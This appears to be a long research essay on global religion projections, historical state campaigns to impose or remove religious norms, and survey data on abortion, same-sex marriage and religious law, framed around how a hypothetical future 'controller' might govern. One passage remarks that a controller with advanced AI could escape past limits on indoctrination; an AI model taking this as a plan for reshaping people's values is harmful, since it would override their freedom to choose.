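A projection is a calculation of what will happen if certain assumptions hold. Pew worked with demographers at a research institute in Austria on the first global set, Pew Research Center's *The Future of World Religions* (2015). The method has six steps:

1. Divide each country's population by age group, sex and religion.
2. Subtract the people in each group who are likely to die in the next few years.
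3. Add immigrants and subtract emigrants.
4. Move some young adults from one religion to another, or to none, at the rates found in surveys that ask people both their present religion and the one they grew up in.
5. Work out how many babies the women in each group will have, and give each baby its mother's religion.
6. Move everyone up to the next age group and repeat.

Suppose a country has 100,000 Muslim women aged 25 to 29, and one in ten gives birth each year. In five years they will have about 50,000 babies, whom the model counts as Muslims aged 0 to 4. About half are girls, who start having children some 20 years later. A young population can therefore keep growing for decades after families become smaller, and an old one can shrink even if families become larger. In the early 1990s, China's fertility fell below the level needed to replace its population, but the population only began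 to shrink about 30 years later.

Some of Pew's assumptions are guesses that fill gaps in the data. Pew assumed that people in the same country have the same life expectancy regardless of religion, and that differences in family size between religious groups within a country will disappear by 2110. It also assumed that religious switching will continue at recent rates. In 2015 it had switching data for only 70 countries, with 42% of the world's people, and assumed no switching in the rest, including China and India.

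Nigeria shows how much family size can matter within one country. Pew estimated in 2015 that Nigerian Muslims had 6.5 children per woman and Nigerian Christians 4.5. On those figures, Muslims would grow from about half of the population to 59% by 2050. If both groups had the same number of children per woman, the Muslim share would stay at about half.

When Pew removed differences in fertility between religious groups inside every country, its worldwide projection hardly changed. The projected Muslim share in 2050 fell from 30% to 29%, and the Christian share rose from 31% to 32%. Most of the worldwide effect of births comes from differences between countries. Muslims in sub-Saharan Africa had 5.6 children per woman, while Muslims in Europe had 2.1. In Tanzania, according to Hackett and colleagues, Muslims have fewer children than other people do. Religious people have more children than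 secular people on average largely because they are more likely to live in places where everyone has more children.

### Projections to 2050, 2060 and 2070

Two years after the first set of projections, Pew Research Center's *The Changing Global Religious Landscape* extended them to 2060. In November 2026, Pew released a new set with a new starting point and data on religious switching from 112 countries and territories. Pew's *Global Religious Futures Dataset* gives estimates for each decade up to 2070, and Business Today's *Islam to be world's largest religion by 2035, Christianity surges in Africa* reports the main results.

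| Published | Unaffiliated at the start | Unaffiliated at the end | Muslims at the end | Christians at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16% (2010) | 13% (2050) | 30% | 31% |
| 2017 | 16% (2015) | 13% (2060) | 31% | 32% |
| 2026 | 24% (2020) | 17% (2070) | 36% | 29% |

All three sets show the religious share of the world rising. In the latest, it goes from about 76% to 83% in 50 years.

In 2015, Pew projected that Muslims and Christians would be equal in number around 2070. It now expects Muslims to outnumber Christians by 2035, with 2.57 billion Muslims and 2.52 billion Christians, according to WFTV's *Muslims are projected to outnumber Christians by 2035*. One reason for the change is that Christians had fallen below 29% of the world's population by 2020, whereas Pew had first projected that their share would stay at about 31% until 2050.

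The number of unaffiliated people falls from 1.91 billion to 1.72 billion in the new projections. In a Pew Research Center *Q&A* (2026), the demographer Conrad Hackett attributes this to China, which loses more than 360 million unaffiliated people as its population shrinks, while the rest of the world gains about 180 million.

China's population decline explains only part of the projected fall in the religiously unaffiliated share of the world's population. If China kept its 2020 population and about nine in ten Chinese people remained unaffiliated, the share would still drop from 24% to about 20%. Most population growth will be in sub-Saharan Africa, where nearly everyone has a religion. Pew expects that region to grow from 14% of the world's population to 27%, while Europe shrinks from 10% to 6%.

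Many countries will nevertheless become less religious. WXXI News' *Muslims will outnumber Christians worldwide by 2035, report says* (2026) reports that Christians will fall to just under 48% of the US population by 2070 and the unaffiliated will rise to 41%, mostly because of people changing religion rather than birth rates. In South Korea, the unaffiliated will reach 60%, according to Business Today.

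The world can become more religious while every country becomes less so. Suppose two countries have 100 people each. In the first, 50% are religious, and in the second 98% are, so the overall share is 74%. A few decades later the shares have fallen to 40% and 97%, but the second country has doubled in size. Now 234 of 300 people are religious, or 78%.

Pew's figures dominate this field. In *Global Christianity 2026*, Zurlo announces separate projections to 2075 by the World Christian Database, a research project focused on Christianity.

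### How the first projections have done so far

The 16% and the 24% in the table are not comparable, because Pew changed how it counts religion in China. For its early work, Pew combined questions about identity, belief and practice, and classed 52% of Chinese people as unaffiliated in 2010. It now uses only a question about identity, as it does elsewhere, which raises the 2010 figure to 87%. In Chinese surveys, this question usually uses the word *zongjiao*, which people understand as organised religion, so someone who makes offerings to a local god may well answer "none".

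The revision raised the world's unaffiliated share in 2010 from 16.4% to 23.3%. China had about 1.3 billion of the world's 6.9 billion people, so a 35-point rise in its unaffiliated share adds about 6.6 points to the worldwide figure, nearly all of the difference. The revision reclassified around 450 million people whose beliefs had not changed. The resulting increase was more than seven times as large as the real change in the unaffiliated share over the following decade.

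Measured the same way in both years, the unaffiliated share rose between 2010 and 2020, although Pew had projected a decline by 2050. The regional figures are a cleaner test of the projections, because the new method hardly affects most regions outside Asia. The next table compares the 2020 estimates with the projections in *The future size of religiously affiliated and unaffiliated populations* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2015).

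| Unaffiliated people (millions) | 2010, as first estimated | Projected for 2050 | Estimated for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 59 | 111 | 114 |
| Europe | 140 | 162 | about 190 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 45 | 65 | 77 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 26 | 50 | 29 |

In the first three regions, the number of unaffiliated people passed the projection for 2050 about 30 years early. Pew had expected religious switching to add 26 million people to the unaffiliated in North America over 40 years. The unaffiliated population there grew by about 55 million in ten years, and births can't account for most of that growth.

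This is a serious failure, but it doesn't refute the worldwide projection. The three regions had only about a quarter of the world's people in 2010, and their share is falling. Most of China's population decline is still to come. The trend in the West may also slow, because Pew's surveys since 2020 suggest that the decline of Christianity in the United States may have levelled off, at least for now.

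Projections of religion are uncertain mainly because rates of religious switching can change within a few years. Births are fairly predictable for a few decades, because most of the women who will have children in the next 20 years are already alive. Deseret News' *What will American religion look like in 50 years?* describes several scenarios for the United States that Pew published in 2022. If switching stopped, 54% of Americans would be Christian in 2070. The share would be 46% if switching continued at recent rates, and 35% if more and more people left Christianity.

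### Births against switching

A simple model shows how births and switching work against each other. Let *p* be the religious share of the population. Religious women have *B* children each and secular women have *b*. Retention, *r*, is the share of people from religious homes who are still religious as adults, and *s* is the share from secular homes who become religious. Then

religious share in the next generation = (*rBp* + *sb*(1 − *p*)) ÷ (*Bp* + *b*(1 − *p*))

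Suppose that 80% of people are religious, that religious women have 2.5 children and secular women 1.7, and that 5% of children from secular homes become religious. The gap in family size is realistic, as Hackett and colleagues (2015) estimated worldwide averages of 2.59 and 1.65.

Out of every 100 women, the 80 who are religious have 200 children and the 20 who are secular have 34. If nobody switched, 200 of the 234 children would be religious, raising the religious share from 80% to 85%. If 90% of the children from religious homes stay religious, 180 remain and about two join from secular homes, so the religious share falls to 78%. If 95% stay, it rises to 82%, and if about 93% stay, it holds steady.

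| Retention | Religious share after one generation | Religious share in the long run | Long run, if family sizes were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | 49% | 20% |
| 90% | 78% | 73% | 33% |
| 93% | 80% | 81% | 42% |
| 95% | 82% | 86% | 50% |
| 99% | 85% | 97% | 83% |

The long-run figures assume that the same rates continue for many generations. Under that assumption, larger families can sustain a religious majority even when one believer in ten leaves. Raising retention from 90% to 95% would turn religion's decline into growth.

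The switching rates in Hackett and colleagues' 2025 report suggest that actual retention, the share of people raised in a religion who remain religious, is about 94%. For every 100 people who grew up with no religion, about 24 others left a religion and 7.5 of the 100 took one up. If 24% of adults are now unaffiliated, about 21% must have grown up that way, and 5% must have left a religion. The other 79% grew up religious, so the 5% who left are about 6% of that group.

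The simple model therefore implies that the religious share should be rising slightly, but it fell in the 2010s. One possible reason is that people in the model can leave their religion only as young adults. In the United States, the unaffiliated share rose from 16.5% to 29.7% in ten years. Young people leaving could not have caused such a fast rise on their own, so many older Americans must also have stopped calling themselves Christian.

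Retention also varies widely by religion. About 83% of people raised Christian are still Christian, and 78% of those raised Buddhist are still Buddhist. For Muslims and Hindus the figure is about 99%, although Pew has no data for some Muslim countries, including Saudi Arabia, and assumes that nobody there switches. Many of the countries with the largest families therefore also have the highest retention, and the projected rise of religion depends on both continuing.

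### The dispute over births

Some scholars think the world will become more religious and more conservative because religious people have more children. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued this in his 2010 book, *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* He emphasized strict religious groups, which have large families and whose children mostly stay in the group. Such groups are small today, but their growth compounds. A group of one million people that doubled every 25 years would have 16 million members after a century and about a billion after 250 years.

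Tom Vogl and Jeremy Freese argued in 2020 that differences in family size make each generation of Americans more conservative on family matters, such as abortion and same-sex marriage, than it would be if everyone had the same number of children. Americans with conservative views on these matters tend to have more children, and children tend to share their parents' views.

Births slowly push American opinion in a conservative direction, but people changing their minds can move it faster the other way. Acceptance of homosexuality in the United States, for example, has grown a great deal in recent decades.

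The opposing view is based on how religions decline. In 2025 the sociologist Jörg Stolz and his colleagues described three stages that unfold over generations. First people take part in worship less often, then religion becomes less important to them, and finally they stop naming a religion. If this is right, a country where 99% of people keep their religion might be stably religious or in the first stage of decline, and counts of affiliation can't distinguish the two. Projections that carry today's switching rates forward would miss the later stages.

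Some societies may not go through these stages. Hackett and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that no Muslim-majority country had become rich and then seen large numbers of people leave religion, and that almost everyone in India had remained religiously affiliated through great social change. Affiliation is also high in Israel and several rich Muslim countries. Iran could be the first counterexample among Muslim countries, but the evidence from GAMAAN's surveys of volunteers is too weak to establish that.

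Religious families are also getting smaller in many places. Fertility in India, where almost all Hindus live, fell from 5.9 children per woman in 1950 to 2.5 in 2010. Business Today reports that Pew expects Muslim fertility to fall from 3.1 children per woman to 2.2 by the late 2060s. In the simple model, if religious women had 2.0 children instead of 2.5, the retention needed to keep the religious share at 80% would rise from 93% to 96%. If they had no more children than secular women, it would be about 99%.

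Muslim fertility may be declining more slowly than expected, however. Pew estimated it at 3.1 children per woman in both the early 2010s and the early 2020s, although in 2017 it had projected a fall to 2.9 by the second half of the 2010s. Revised data may explain some of the difference.

The world is likely to become more religious over the next few decades, because so many of its young women live in religious countries. After that, the trend depends on whether Africans and Muslims start to leave religion as their countries become richer and better educated, and there is no good evidence on whether they will. Those same changes tend to reduce family size, so religious populations could start having fewer children and losing more members at the same time.

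### Why affiliation is a poor guide to attitudes

These projections estimate how people will identify religiously, not how they will think about sex or the family, and people in the same category can believe very different things. In the United States, 54% of unaffiliated adults believe in God or a universal spirit, according to Hackett and colleagues. In China, 21% of unaffiliated adults burn incense to deities at least a few times a year. In Pew's surveys, Christians in Sweden and Kenya also differ enormously in their views on abortion. A rise in the affiliated share from 76% to 83% is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how many people would object to a permissive law.

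Where people live is a better guide. Suppose that 90% of people in sub-Saharan Africa, 20% of Europeans and 55% of people everywhere else disapprove of homosexuality. Based on the regions' 2020 populations, 56% of the world would disapprove. If no region changed its views, projected population changes would raise that figure to 62% by 2070.

Half a century of population change would thus move world opinion by about six points. But in Kenya, disapproval of divorce fell by 29 points in 12 years. To predict how a future population would react to a set of rules, it is therefore more useful to know whether attitudes are changing in Africa and Asia than how many people will call themselves Christian or Muslim.

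### How a controller would upset the projections

Pew warns that wars, political upheavals and other shocks could overturn its projections. A controller would be an unusual shock because it could change the rates on purpose and keep them changed.

The projections assume that children take their mother's religion and keep it until they are young adults. A controller who ran the schools, or took over more of children's upbringing, could weaken or strengthen that link. A controller could also make it easier or harder to leave a religion. Five of the six Gulf states already ban leaving Islam, at least in law. In Mozambique, the Christian share has been growing since the government ended an anti-religious campaign in the 1980s.

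In the simple model, changes of this kind quickly outweigh the effect of births. If a secular controller reduced retention to 50% and everything else stayed the same, the religious share would fall from 80% to 43% in one generation and to 29% in two, even though religious women still had more children. A religious controller who raised retention to 99% and converted half of the children from secular homes would raise the share to 92% and then 96%. The model does not cover whether any government could achieve such rates or whether the converts would be sincere.

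A controller could also decide how long small groups keep growing. A strict community can double every generation only if it is allowed to teach its own children and live apart from people who might draw them away. If a tolerant controller lasted for centuries, such communities could become a large part of humanity. A hostile controller could limit their growth by closing their schools while the communities were still small.

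Projections are therefore most useful for describing the first people a controller would govern. If the controller took power in 2070, perhaps five in six of those people would have a religion. But after two or three generations of controlled schooling, the number of believers and the number of people who objected to the rules would depend more on the controller's choices than on anything demographers can measure today.

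## Historical cases: states that imposed secular or religious norms

The model of births and switching left open whether any government can make large numbers of children drop or keep their parents' religion. In the twentieth century, the Soviet Union, Albania and East Germany worked against religion, Iran's rulers enforced it, and Romania tried to make women have more children for reasons unrelated to faith. France's ban on headscarves in schools is a much milder case, but researchers have measured its effects more carefully.

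### The Soviet Union

After the 1917 revolution, the Communist Party set out to replace religion with what it called scientific atheism. Froese (2004), in *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia*, describes the methods. The state killed or imprisoned clergy, taught atheism in schools and asked some pupils to convert a relative as homework. For a time it replaced the seven-day week with a six-day one, so that Sunday often fell on a working day. The number of Russian Orthodox churches fell from 54,000 in 1914 to 4,200 in 1941. It recovered to 17,500 by 1958, but a new campaign cut it to 7,500 by 1966.

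The League of Militant Atheists, the Soviet Union's official body for campaigning against religion, had planned to make the country fully secular by 1937, and its president had a question on religion added to that year's census. Just over 56% of people said they were believers. The authorities stopped the analysis and never asked the question in a census again. The true figure was probably higher, because admitting belief was dangerous during Stalin's purges.

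Later figures are even harder to trust. A survey of 60,000 people in the Voronezh region in the late 1960s classed only 22% as religious. It also classed 12% as "active atheists", which would be about 29 million people nationwide, but the official atheist society had only 1.8 million members. None of the respondents with higher education counted as religious, compared with 69% of those who could not read. Education may have weakened people's faith, but educated people also had more reason to hide it because they had better jobs to lose.

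Froese prefers an estimate that about half the population still believed in 1970. It comes from Christian researchers whose figures for Russia include "crypto-Christians", people who hid their faith and whom nobody could reliably count. The true share could be anywhere between the two figures.

Churchgoing collapsed more clearly than belief did. According to Russians' later memories of childhood, only 4% of parents attended church by 1970, and only half of those took their children.

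Some historians argue that persecution strengthened faith. Freeze (2012), in *Subversive Atheism*, suggests that early Soviet policy made a religious upsurge possible in the 1920s. Froese (2008), in *Dreams of Secularization*, writes that destroying churches could inspire belief by making people feel that the state was unjust. This may have slowed religion's decline but did not prevent it. Nearly everyone in the region had been religious in 1900, so even the 1937 figure was a large fall. Froese calls the campaign a failure, which is fair judged by the Party's own goal of eliminating religion.

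Once the restrictions eased, religion grew again. About 100 million people in the former Soviet Union joined religious groups for the first time over some 30 years, according to *After Atheism* (Froese 2004). But membership recovered far more than practice. In a 2015 Pew survey, about seven in ten Russian adults called themselves Orthodox, while fewer than one in ten attended church weekly. Many Orthodox Russians may see their religion mainly as part of being Russian.

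### Albania

Albania's communist government went further and banned religion entirely in 1967, even in private (Clayer, 2003, *God in the "Land of the Mercedes"*). That year the state destroyed or confiscated more than 2,000 religious buildings, according to Christianity Today's *Albania Awakens from Atheism* (1991). People who believed in God or practised a religion risked three to ten years in prison, according to Shehu and Zaloshnja's *Statistical Study on Religious Belief in Albania*. The ban lasted until 1990.

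Shehu and Zaloshnja's conclusion that Albanians were still deeply rooted in their faith is true of some parts of religion but not others. Villagers rebuilt the tombs of local saints within months. In a survey that the University of Tirana published in 1999, more than 70% of people said religion was very or quite important. But only 12% went to a place of worship at least once a week, and Clayer describes a younger generation to whom an atheist environment often seemed natural.

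Albanians had also lost much of their religious knowledge. "We believe in God, but we don't know what he requires," one woman told Christianity Today. Much of the teaching and money came from abroad. In 1995 only 14% of the Catholic clergy working in Albania were Albanians from Albania, and in the early 1990s foreign donors supplied 90% of the main Muslim organisation's budget.

Religious practice was still weak a generation later. In 2017, 37% of Albanians described themselves as practising a religion, but fewer than two in ten regularly took part in its rituals (Vurmo, Sulstarova and Papa, *Religious tolerance in Albania*, 2018).

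The next table compares the last census before communist rule with the counts for 2023 that the Albanian government has published.

| | 1942 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim, including Bektashi | 69% | 51% |
| Orthodox | 21% | 7% |
| Catholic | 10% | 8% |
| Believers without a denomination | – | 14% |
| Atheists | – | 4% |
| No answer | – | 16% |

After 23 years of compulsory atheism and three decades of freedom, few Albanians call themselves atheists. But the share who name one of the three traditional religions has fallen from 100% to about two-thirds. The ban can't explain all of the decline. For example, the population of Orthodox districts grew more slowly than that of the rest of the country even under communism, and many Orthodox Albanians have since moved to Greece.

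The religious communities also survived the ban as social groups. According to Country Studies' *The Revival of Religion*, a study in the 1980s found that over 95% of young people were choosing spouses from their own religious background. Country Studies treats this as a sign that the campaign had backfired, because mixed marriages had "not been uncommon" before the campaign. Clayer, however, says only that mixed marriages remained rare, so marriage patterns may not have changed.

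### Where unbelief lasted

East Germany's rulers left most churches open but made it harder for active Christians to get a university place or a good job. The state also promoted the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ceremony that competed with church confirmation. Around 1950 more than nine in ten East Germans belonged to a church, but by 1989 only about three in ten did.

The former East Germany saw no large religious revival after reunification, even though western churches brought in money and clergy. In 2008, 52% of people in the former East said they did not believe in God, compared with 10% in the former West, according to the International Social Survey Programme. By then, most Easterners had lived for nearly two decades in a country that did not penalize religion.

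Soviet Estonia used a similar ceremony, the Summer Days of Youth. Froese reports that it grew from 36 participants in 1957 to 7,000 in 1961, while annual church confirmations fell from 10,000 to 2,730, and then to fewer than 500 by 1970. Estonia is now one of the least religious countries in the world.

But the state may be only partly responsible. Finland is also traditionally Lutheran and never had a communist government, yet no more than 10% of people in either Finland or Estonia call religion very important, so some of Estonia's decline would probably have happened anyway. In Germany, people in the eastern regions already went to church less before the war, and about a fifth of the East German population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If committed Christians were more likely to leave, the gap would have widened without anyone losing faith. These factors could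 explain some, but probably not all, of the 42-point gap.

Communist rule had very different results in Poland, where most people still believe in God. A common explanation is that Poles saw the Catholic Church as a defender of the nation against a government that Moscow had imposed. Moscow also imposed a government on Estonia, but many Estonians associated the Lutheran Church with the German landowners who had once ruled them. The explanation fits both countries, but historians came up with it after they knew the outcomes.

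### France's headscarf ban

In 2004 France banned conspicuous religious symbols from state primary and secondary schools. The law covers large crosses, Sikh turbans and Jewish skullcaps, but it mostly affected Muslim girls who wore headscarves. Pupils largely obeyed the ban. At the start of the 2004 school year, 639 out of ten million arrived with such symbols, compared with 1,465 cases that schools had dealt with in the previous year.

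*Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West* (Abdelgadir and Fouka, 2020) tested how the ban affected Muslim girls. It compared French-born women whose fathers came from North Africa or the Middle East with other French-born women. Within each group, it compared women born from 1986 onward, who were young enough to be at school under the ban, with slightly older women. Suppose 24% of the older Muslim women and 18% of the older non-Muslim women had no secondary qualification, compared with 26% and 16% of the younger women. The gap would have grown from 6 points to 10, and this method would attribute the extra 4 points to the ban. The method is sound only if the gap would have stayed the same without the ban. The actual gap had been steady or slowly closing before the ban.

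The actual increase was 3.9 points, a large rise given that only 19% of all women in the sample lacked a secondary qualification. The affected Muslim women were also 3.7 points less likely to have a job. Affected women in a separate survey were more religious than the comparison would predict, and more likely to say they felt French. Religiosity rose most among women from devout backgrounds, and attachment to France rose most among women from more assimilated ones.

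The effect on schooling seems too large to come only from the few girls who wore headscarves. Abdelgadir and Fouka argue that the law made schools more hostile to all Muslim girls. Two findings support this explanation. The affected women reported more racism at school but not in the street or in shops, and the law had little lasting effect on Muslim boys.

Other researchers disagree about the ban's effects. In *Effects of Banning the Veil in French Schools* (Economic Policy), Éric Maurin and Nicolás Navarrete Hernandez found that the ban coincided with an improvement. They also found no effect of the 2004 law on girls who were 13 or younger that year, as Abdelgadir and Fouka acknowledge. Much of the harm may therefore have come from the transition, when schools made older girls give up something they already wore. Some schools had also banned headscarves well before 2004, which makes it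 harder to say when the policy began.

### Iran

Iran's rulers have both banned and required the veil within one lifetime. Reza Shah banned it in 1936, and police pulled veils off women in the street. Some devout women stopped leaving home, and many veiled again after he lost his throne in 1941. During the protests that brought down his son in 1978 and 1979, some women who normally went uncovered wore a veil to show their opposition.

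The Islamic Republic then made it compulsory for women to cover their hair. Thousands of women marched against the plan in March 1979, but by 1983 a woman could legally be flogged for appearing in public without a headscarf. In September 2022, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her clothing. Security forces killed several hundred people during the months of protest that followed. Afterwards, many women in the big cities went out with their hair uncovered.

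It is harder to tell whether religious rule has made Iranians less religious. GAMAAN's anonymous surveys, discussed earlier, suggest that many people hide their unbelief, but the surveys rely on volunteers, and no comparable survey exists from the 1970s.

Family life in Iran became less traditional in some ways. The average number of children per woman fell from more than six in the early 1980s to about two by the early 2000s, partly because the government promoted contraception from 1989. Women came to make up more than half of university students, possibly in part because devout parents were more willing to send their daughters to universities that followed religious rules. Abdelgadir and Fouka cite a similar finding from Turkey, where girls' schooling improved in municipalities with more Islamic politicians in office. This finding and their results from France suggest that girls from devout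 families may stay in education longer when schools accommodate their religion.

### Romania's Decree 770

Romania had allowed abortion since 1957, and by the mid-1960s women were having about four abortions for every birth. In October 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's communist government banned abortion with Decree 770 to increase the population. The main exceptions were for women over 45, women with at least four children, and cases of rape or serious medical danger. Contraceptives were also hard to get.

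Births nearly doubled, from about 274,000 in 1966 to 528,000 in 1967. But couples found ways around the ban, including illegal abortions, and by the early 1980s women were having about two children each, almost the same as in 1966. The state responded with tighter controls, such as gynaecological checks at workplaces.

Roughly 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions while the decree was in force, and by the 1980s Romania had the highest rate of maternal deaths in Europe. About 100,000 children were living in state institutions in 1989, most of whom had at least one living parent. Poverty and poor support for families were also to blame, so we can't attribute all of them to the decree.

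Romania's new government repealed the decree in December 1989, within days of Ceaușescu's fall. In 1990 Romanian women had about three abortions for every birth, and the maternal death rate fell by about half. The decree had lasted 23 years, as long as Albania's ban on religion, but there is no sign that it persuaded many Romanians to want larger families.

### Gender roles in divided Germany

State-socialist governments also wanted women to have paid jobs, partly because they needed workers and partly because they believed in women's economic equality. In *Politico-Economic Regimes and Attitudes*, Campa and Serafinelli (2019) compared East and West Germans to test whether such a policy could change attitudes as well as behaviour. They found that East German women were more likely to consider success at work important, and that East Germans in general were less likely to hold traditional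 views of gender roles.

Campa and Serafinelli point out in *Women, work, and socialism* that governments do not choose their populations at random, so a simple comparison of East and West could mislead. Their main solution, described in an earlier draft (Campa and Serafinelli, 2017), uses the location of the former border. Two villages a few kilometres apart probably had similar views in 1945. If attitudes change abruptly at the border instead of gradually with distance, the difference in government is the most likely cause.

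This evidence is better than that from most of the historical cases, but it has two weaknesses. More women already worked in the eastern regions before the war, and people with traditional views may have been more likely to leave for the West. The border method reduces the first problem more than the second.

The East German state told people what to think about women's work, but it also gave women jobs and nursery places. A girl who grew up there saw most of the mothers around her go out to work. Romania's decree gave women almost nothing that would make a large family easier to raise. This may be why East Germans came to share their rulers' view of women's work while Romanians kept trying to have small families.

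### Why the results differ

Force alone seems to be a poor way to change values. The harshest bans, in Albania and Romania, changed behaviour while they lasted, but Albanians returned to their religious identities and Romanians to abortion as soon as they could. East Germany relied more on careers and ceremonies, and the change lasted. Its policies also reached people in their teens, before they had formed adult habits.

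With so few cases, this is only a plausible guess. Each government did many things at once. The Soviet Union, for example, also taught millions of people to read and moved them to cities, which may weaken religion even without persecution. Neighbouring countries also influenced one another, and several of these governments shared an ideology, so the cases are not independent.

The list of cases is also biased towards failure, because when an imposed norm succeeds completely, people stop thinking of it as imposed. Sweden's kings forced Lutheranism on a Catholic population in the sixteenth century and put down revolts against it. Within a few generations most Swedes regarded Lutheranism as their own faith. Counting cases like this would make rulers look much better at changing values than the twentieth-century record does.

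Rulers also relied on teachers and officials, some of whom quietly disagreed with them, and could rarely see what a grandmother taught at home. A controller with advanced AI might not have these limits, so past failures are weak evidence that such a controller would fail.

### Approval that the ruler produced

If a controller's subjects came to share the controller's values, polls would eventually show that most people approved of the rules. It is not obvious how much this approval should count.

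Suppose a secular ruler controls every school in one world and a religious ruler controls every school in another, and after 60 years 90% of young adults in each world approve of the rules they grew up with. Each ruler could cite this figure as proof of having ruled well, yet the two sets of rules contradict each other. If approval counted no matter how rulers produced it, their best strategy would be to indoctrinate people thoroughly.

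But we can't ignore approval just because people learned it, since that would rule out almost every opinion. Everyone gets values from parents, schools and neighbours. A Swede who supports gender equality and an Indonesian who thinks morality requires God both learned their views from their societies.

A more reasonable test is whether people still approve of an imposed norm once they can hear the alternatives and safely choose one. The end of communist rule provided some evidence. Romanians abandoned the norm of large families at once. From 1990, East Germans could join a church without risking their careers, but most still didn't. It is therefore hard to attribute their unbelief only to fear or habit, even if the state helped to produce it.

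Even this test can overstate how far a ruler persuaded people. The Albanian woman who did not know what God required was free to practise a religion by 1991, but she had lost most of what she needed to do so. People may keep a new way of life because they prefer it, or because nobody is left to teach them the old one. It is hard to tell which from a survey of the next generation.

Later approval also does not undo the harm to the people who suffered because of the change, such as the priests the Soviet state shot. Someone who welcomes the secular society that followed can still think nobody had the right to create it that way.

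If the East German and Romanian governments had not fallen, we could not ask how their people felt once they were free to choose. A controller who stayed in power could prevent us from finding out by never offering people a real alternative, and we would learn very little from high approval in polls.

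## What people want the law to enforce

People can think something is wrong without wanting to forbid it. In Pew surveys, 67% of Indians called abortion morally unacceptable in 2025, but only 37% said in 2023 that it should be illegal in all or most cases. Many Indians who disapprove of abortion would therefore object to a controller who banned it.

A controller would have to choose between a permissive rule, which leaves a contested behaviour to each person, and a prohibitive rule, which forbids it to everyone. How many people would object to each rule depends on what they want the law to do, and fewer surveys cover that than cover morality.

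### Abortion and same-sex marriage

Across 27 places surveyed in 2023 and 2024, a median of 66% of adults wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and a median of 30% wanted it to be illegal, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for legal abortion is widespread in many places, especially in Europe*. Support for same-sex marriage varies even more, from 92% in Sweden to 2% in Nigeria among the 32 places covered in Pew's *How people around the world view same-sex marriage*.

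The table compares the views on morality that Evans and colleagues report for 2025 with views on the law. The legal figures come from Pew Research Center's *Topline Questionnaire* (2024) for abortion and its *Topline Questionnaire* (2023) for marriage. They are all from 2023, except the American figure on abortion, which is from 2024.

| | Abortion is wrong | Abortion should be illegal | Homosexuality is wrong | Opposes same-sex marriage |
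|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 86% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| Indonesia | 93% | 82% | 93% | 92% |
| Kenya | 81% | 88% | 80% | 90% |
| Brazil | 73% | 70% | 28% | 40% |
| India | 67% | 37% | 59% | 43% |
| United States | 47% | 36% | 39% | 34% |
| South Korea | 42% | 30% | 56% | 56% |
| Poland | 32% | 36% | 28% | 54% |
| Hungary | 18% | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Sweden | 5% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

In all 24 countries with both figures except India, the share of people who want abortion to be illegal is at most 12 points below the share who disapprove of it. This makes sense, because many opponents think abortion kills someone, and few people would leave a killing to individual conscience. People who disapprove of divorce or contraception have less reason to want a ban.

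In Nigeria, Kenya and Poland, more people want abortion to be illegal than call it morally unacceptable. Pew asked different people in different years, so differences of a few points mean little.

As with same-sex marriage, the law may shape opinion on abortion as well as reflect it. India has allowed abortion on broad grounds since 1971, and Indians who disapprove of it may have got used to the law. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, where most people want abortion to be illegal, the law permits it only when the woman's life is at risk.

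Grouping answers into "legal" and "illegal" also obscures how many people want abortion to be legal only in some cases. In 2024, 25% of Americans wanted it to be legal in all cases and 8% wanted it to be illegal in all cases, while two-thirds chose an answer in between. In Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans continue to say abortion should be legal in all* (2026), 60% want it to be legal in all or most cases, slightly fewer than in the previous few years.

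Opposition to same-sex marriage is a poor measure of how many people want to ban homosexuality. In both Hungary and Poland, almost twice as many people oppose same-sex marriage as call homosexuality wrong. Many opponents presumably object to official recognition of gay couples but don't want to punish anyone. Pew hasn't asked a comparable question about criminal bans in these countries, so support for a ban has to be estimated.

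Some of these opinions will probably change as younger generations replace older ones. In Taiwan, three-quarters of adults under 35 support same-sex marriage, compared with about a third of older adults. Younger adults are also more supportive in 20 of the other places Pew surveyed.

### Scripture and the law

A religious controller might take laws from scripture. *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World* (Silver, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from people in 35 countries about the influence of the Bible, the Quran or another local tradition's teachings on national law.

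At least half of adults in Bangladesh, Brazil, Colombia, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Peru and the Philippines want religious teachings to have a great deal of influence on the law. In Australia, Canada and seven western European countries, at least half want the Bible to have no influence. The United States is in between, with 49% wanting it to have at least some influence.

However, wanting scripture to influence the law is different from wanting any particular ban. At least half of Brazilians want the Bible to have a great deal of influence, yet 52% support same-sex marriage. Indians give a similar answer about Hindu teachings, but 59% want abortion to be legal. People may be thinking of teachings on honesty or care for the poor when they answer, or may read the texts differently from their clergy.

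Support for religious law also depends on whose religion it is. Silver and colleagues found that 59% of Muslims in Nigeria want the Quran to have a great deal of influence on the law, but only 17% of Christians do. In India, 57% of Hindus want Hindu teachings to have that much influence, compared with 26% of Muslims. A religious controller could therefore expect much less support from people of other faiths, even devout ones.

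Silver and colleagues also asked whether scripture or the will of the people should have more influence when the two conflict. In Bangladesh, 77% chose the Quran, compared with 17% in Turkey. Another 23% in Turkey chose the will of the people, and most of the rest wanted the Quran to have little or no influence in the first place.

The answers go into a test of "religious nationalism". People count as religious nationalists if they belong to their country's historically predominant religion, see it as very important to national identity, think it very important that the country's leader shares their beliefs, want scripture to influence the law, and put scripture above the will of the people. About 46% of Indonesians and 45% of Bangladeshis meet all these conditions, compared with 6% of Americans and fewer than 1% of Germans and Swedes. No country has a majority who meet them all, but the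 test is so demanding that someone who wants strict religious laws and doesn't care about the leader's faith would fail it.

### Sharia, and for whom

Many Muslims who want religious law don't want to impose it on everyone. Pew's largest survey on the subject, published in 2013, covered more than 38,000 Muslims in 39 countries. According to The Washington Times (2026), 86% of Muslims in Malaysia, 84% in Pakistan and 74% in Egypt wanted sharia, or Islamic law, to be the official law. The share in Azerbaijan was 8%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Survey*.

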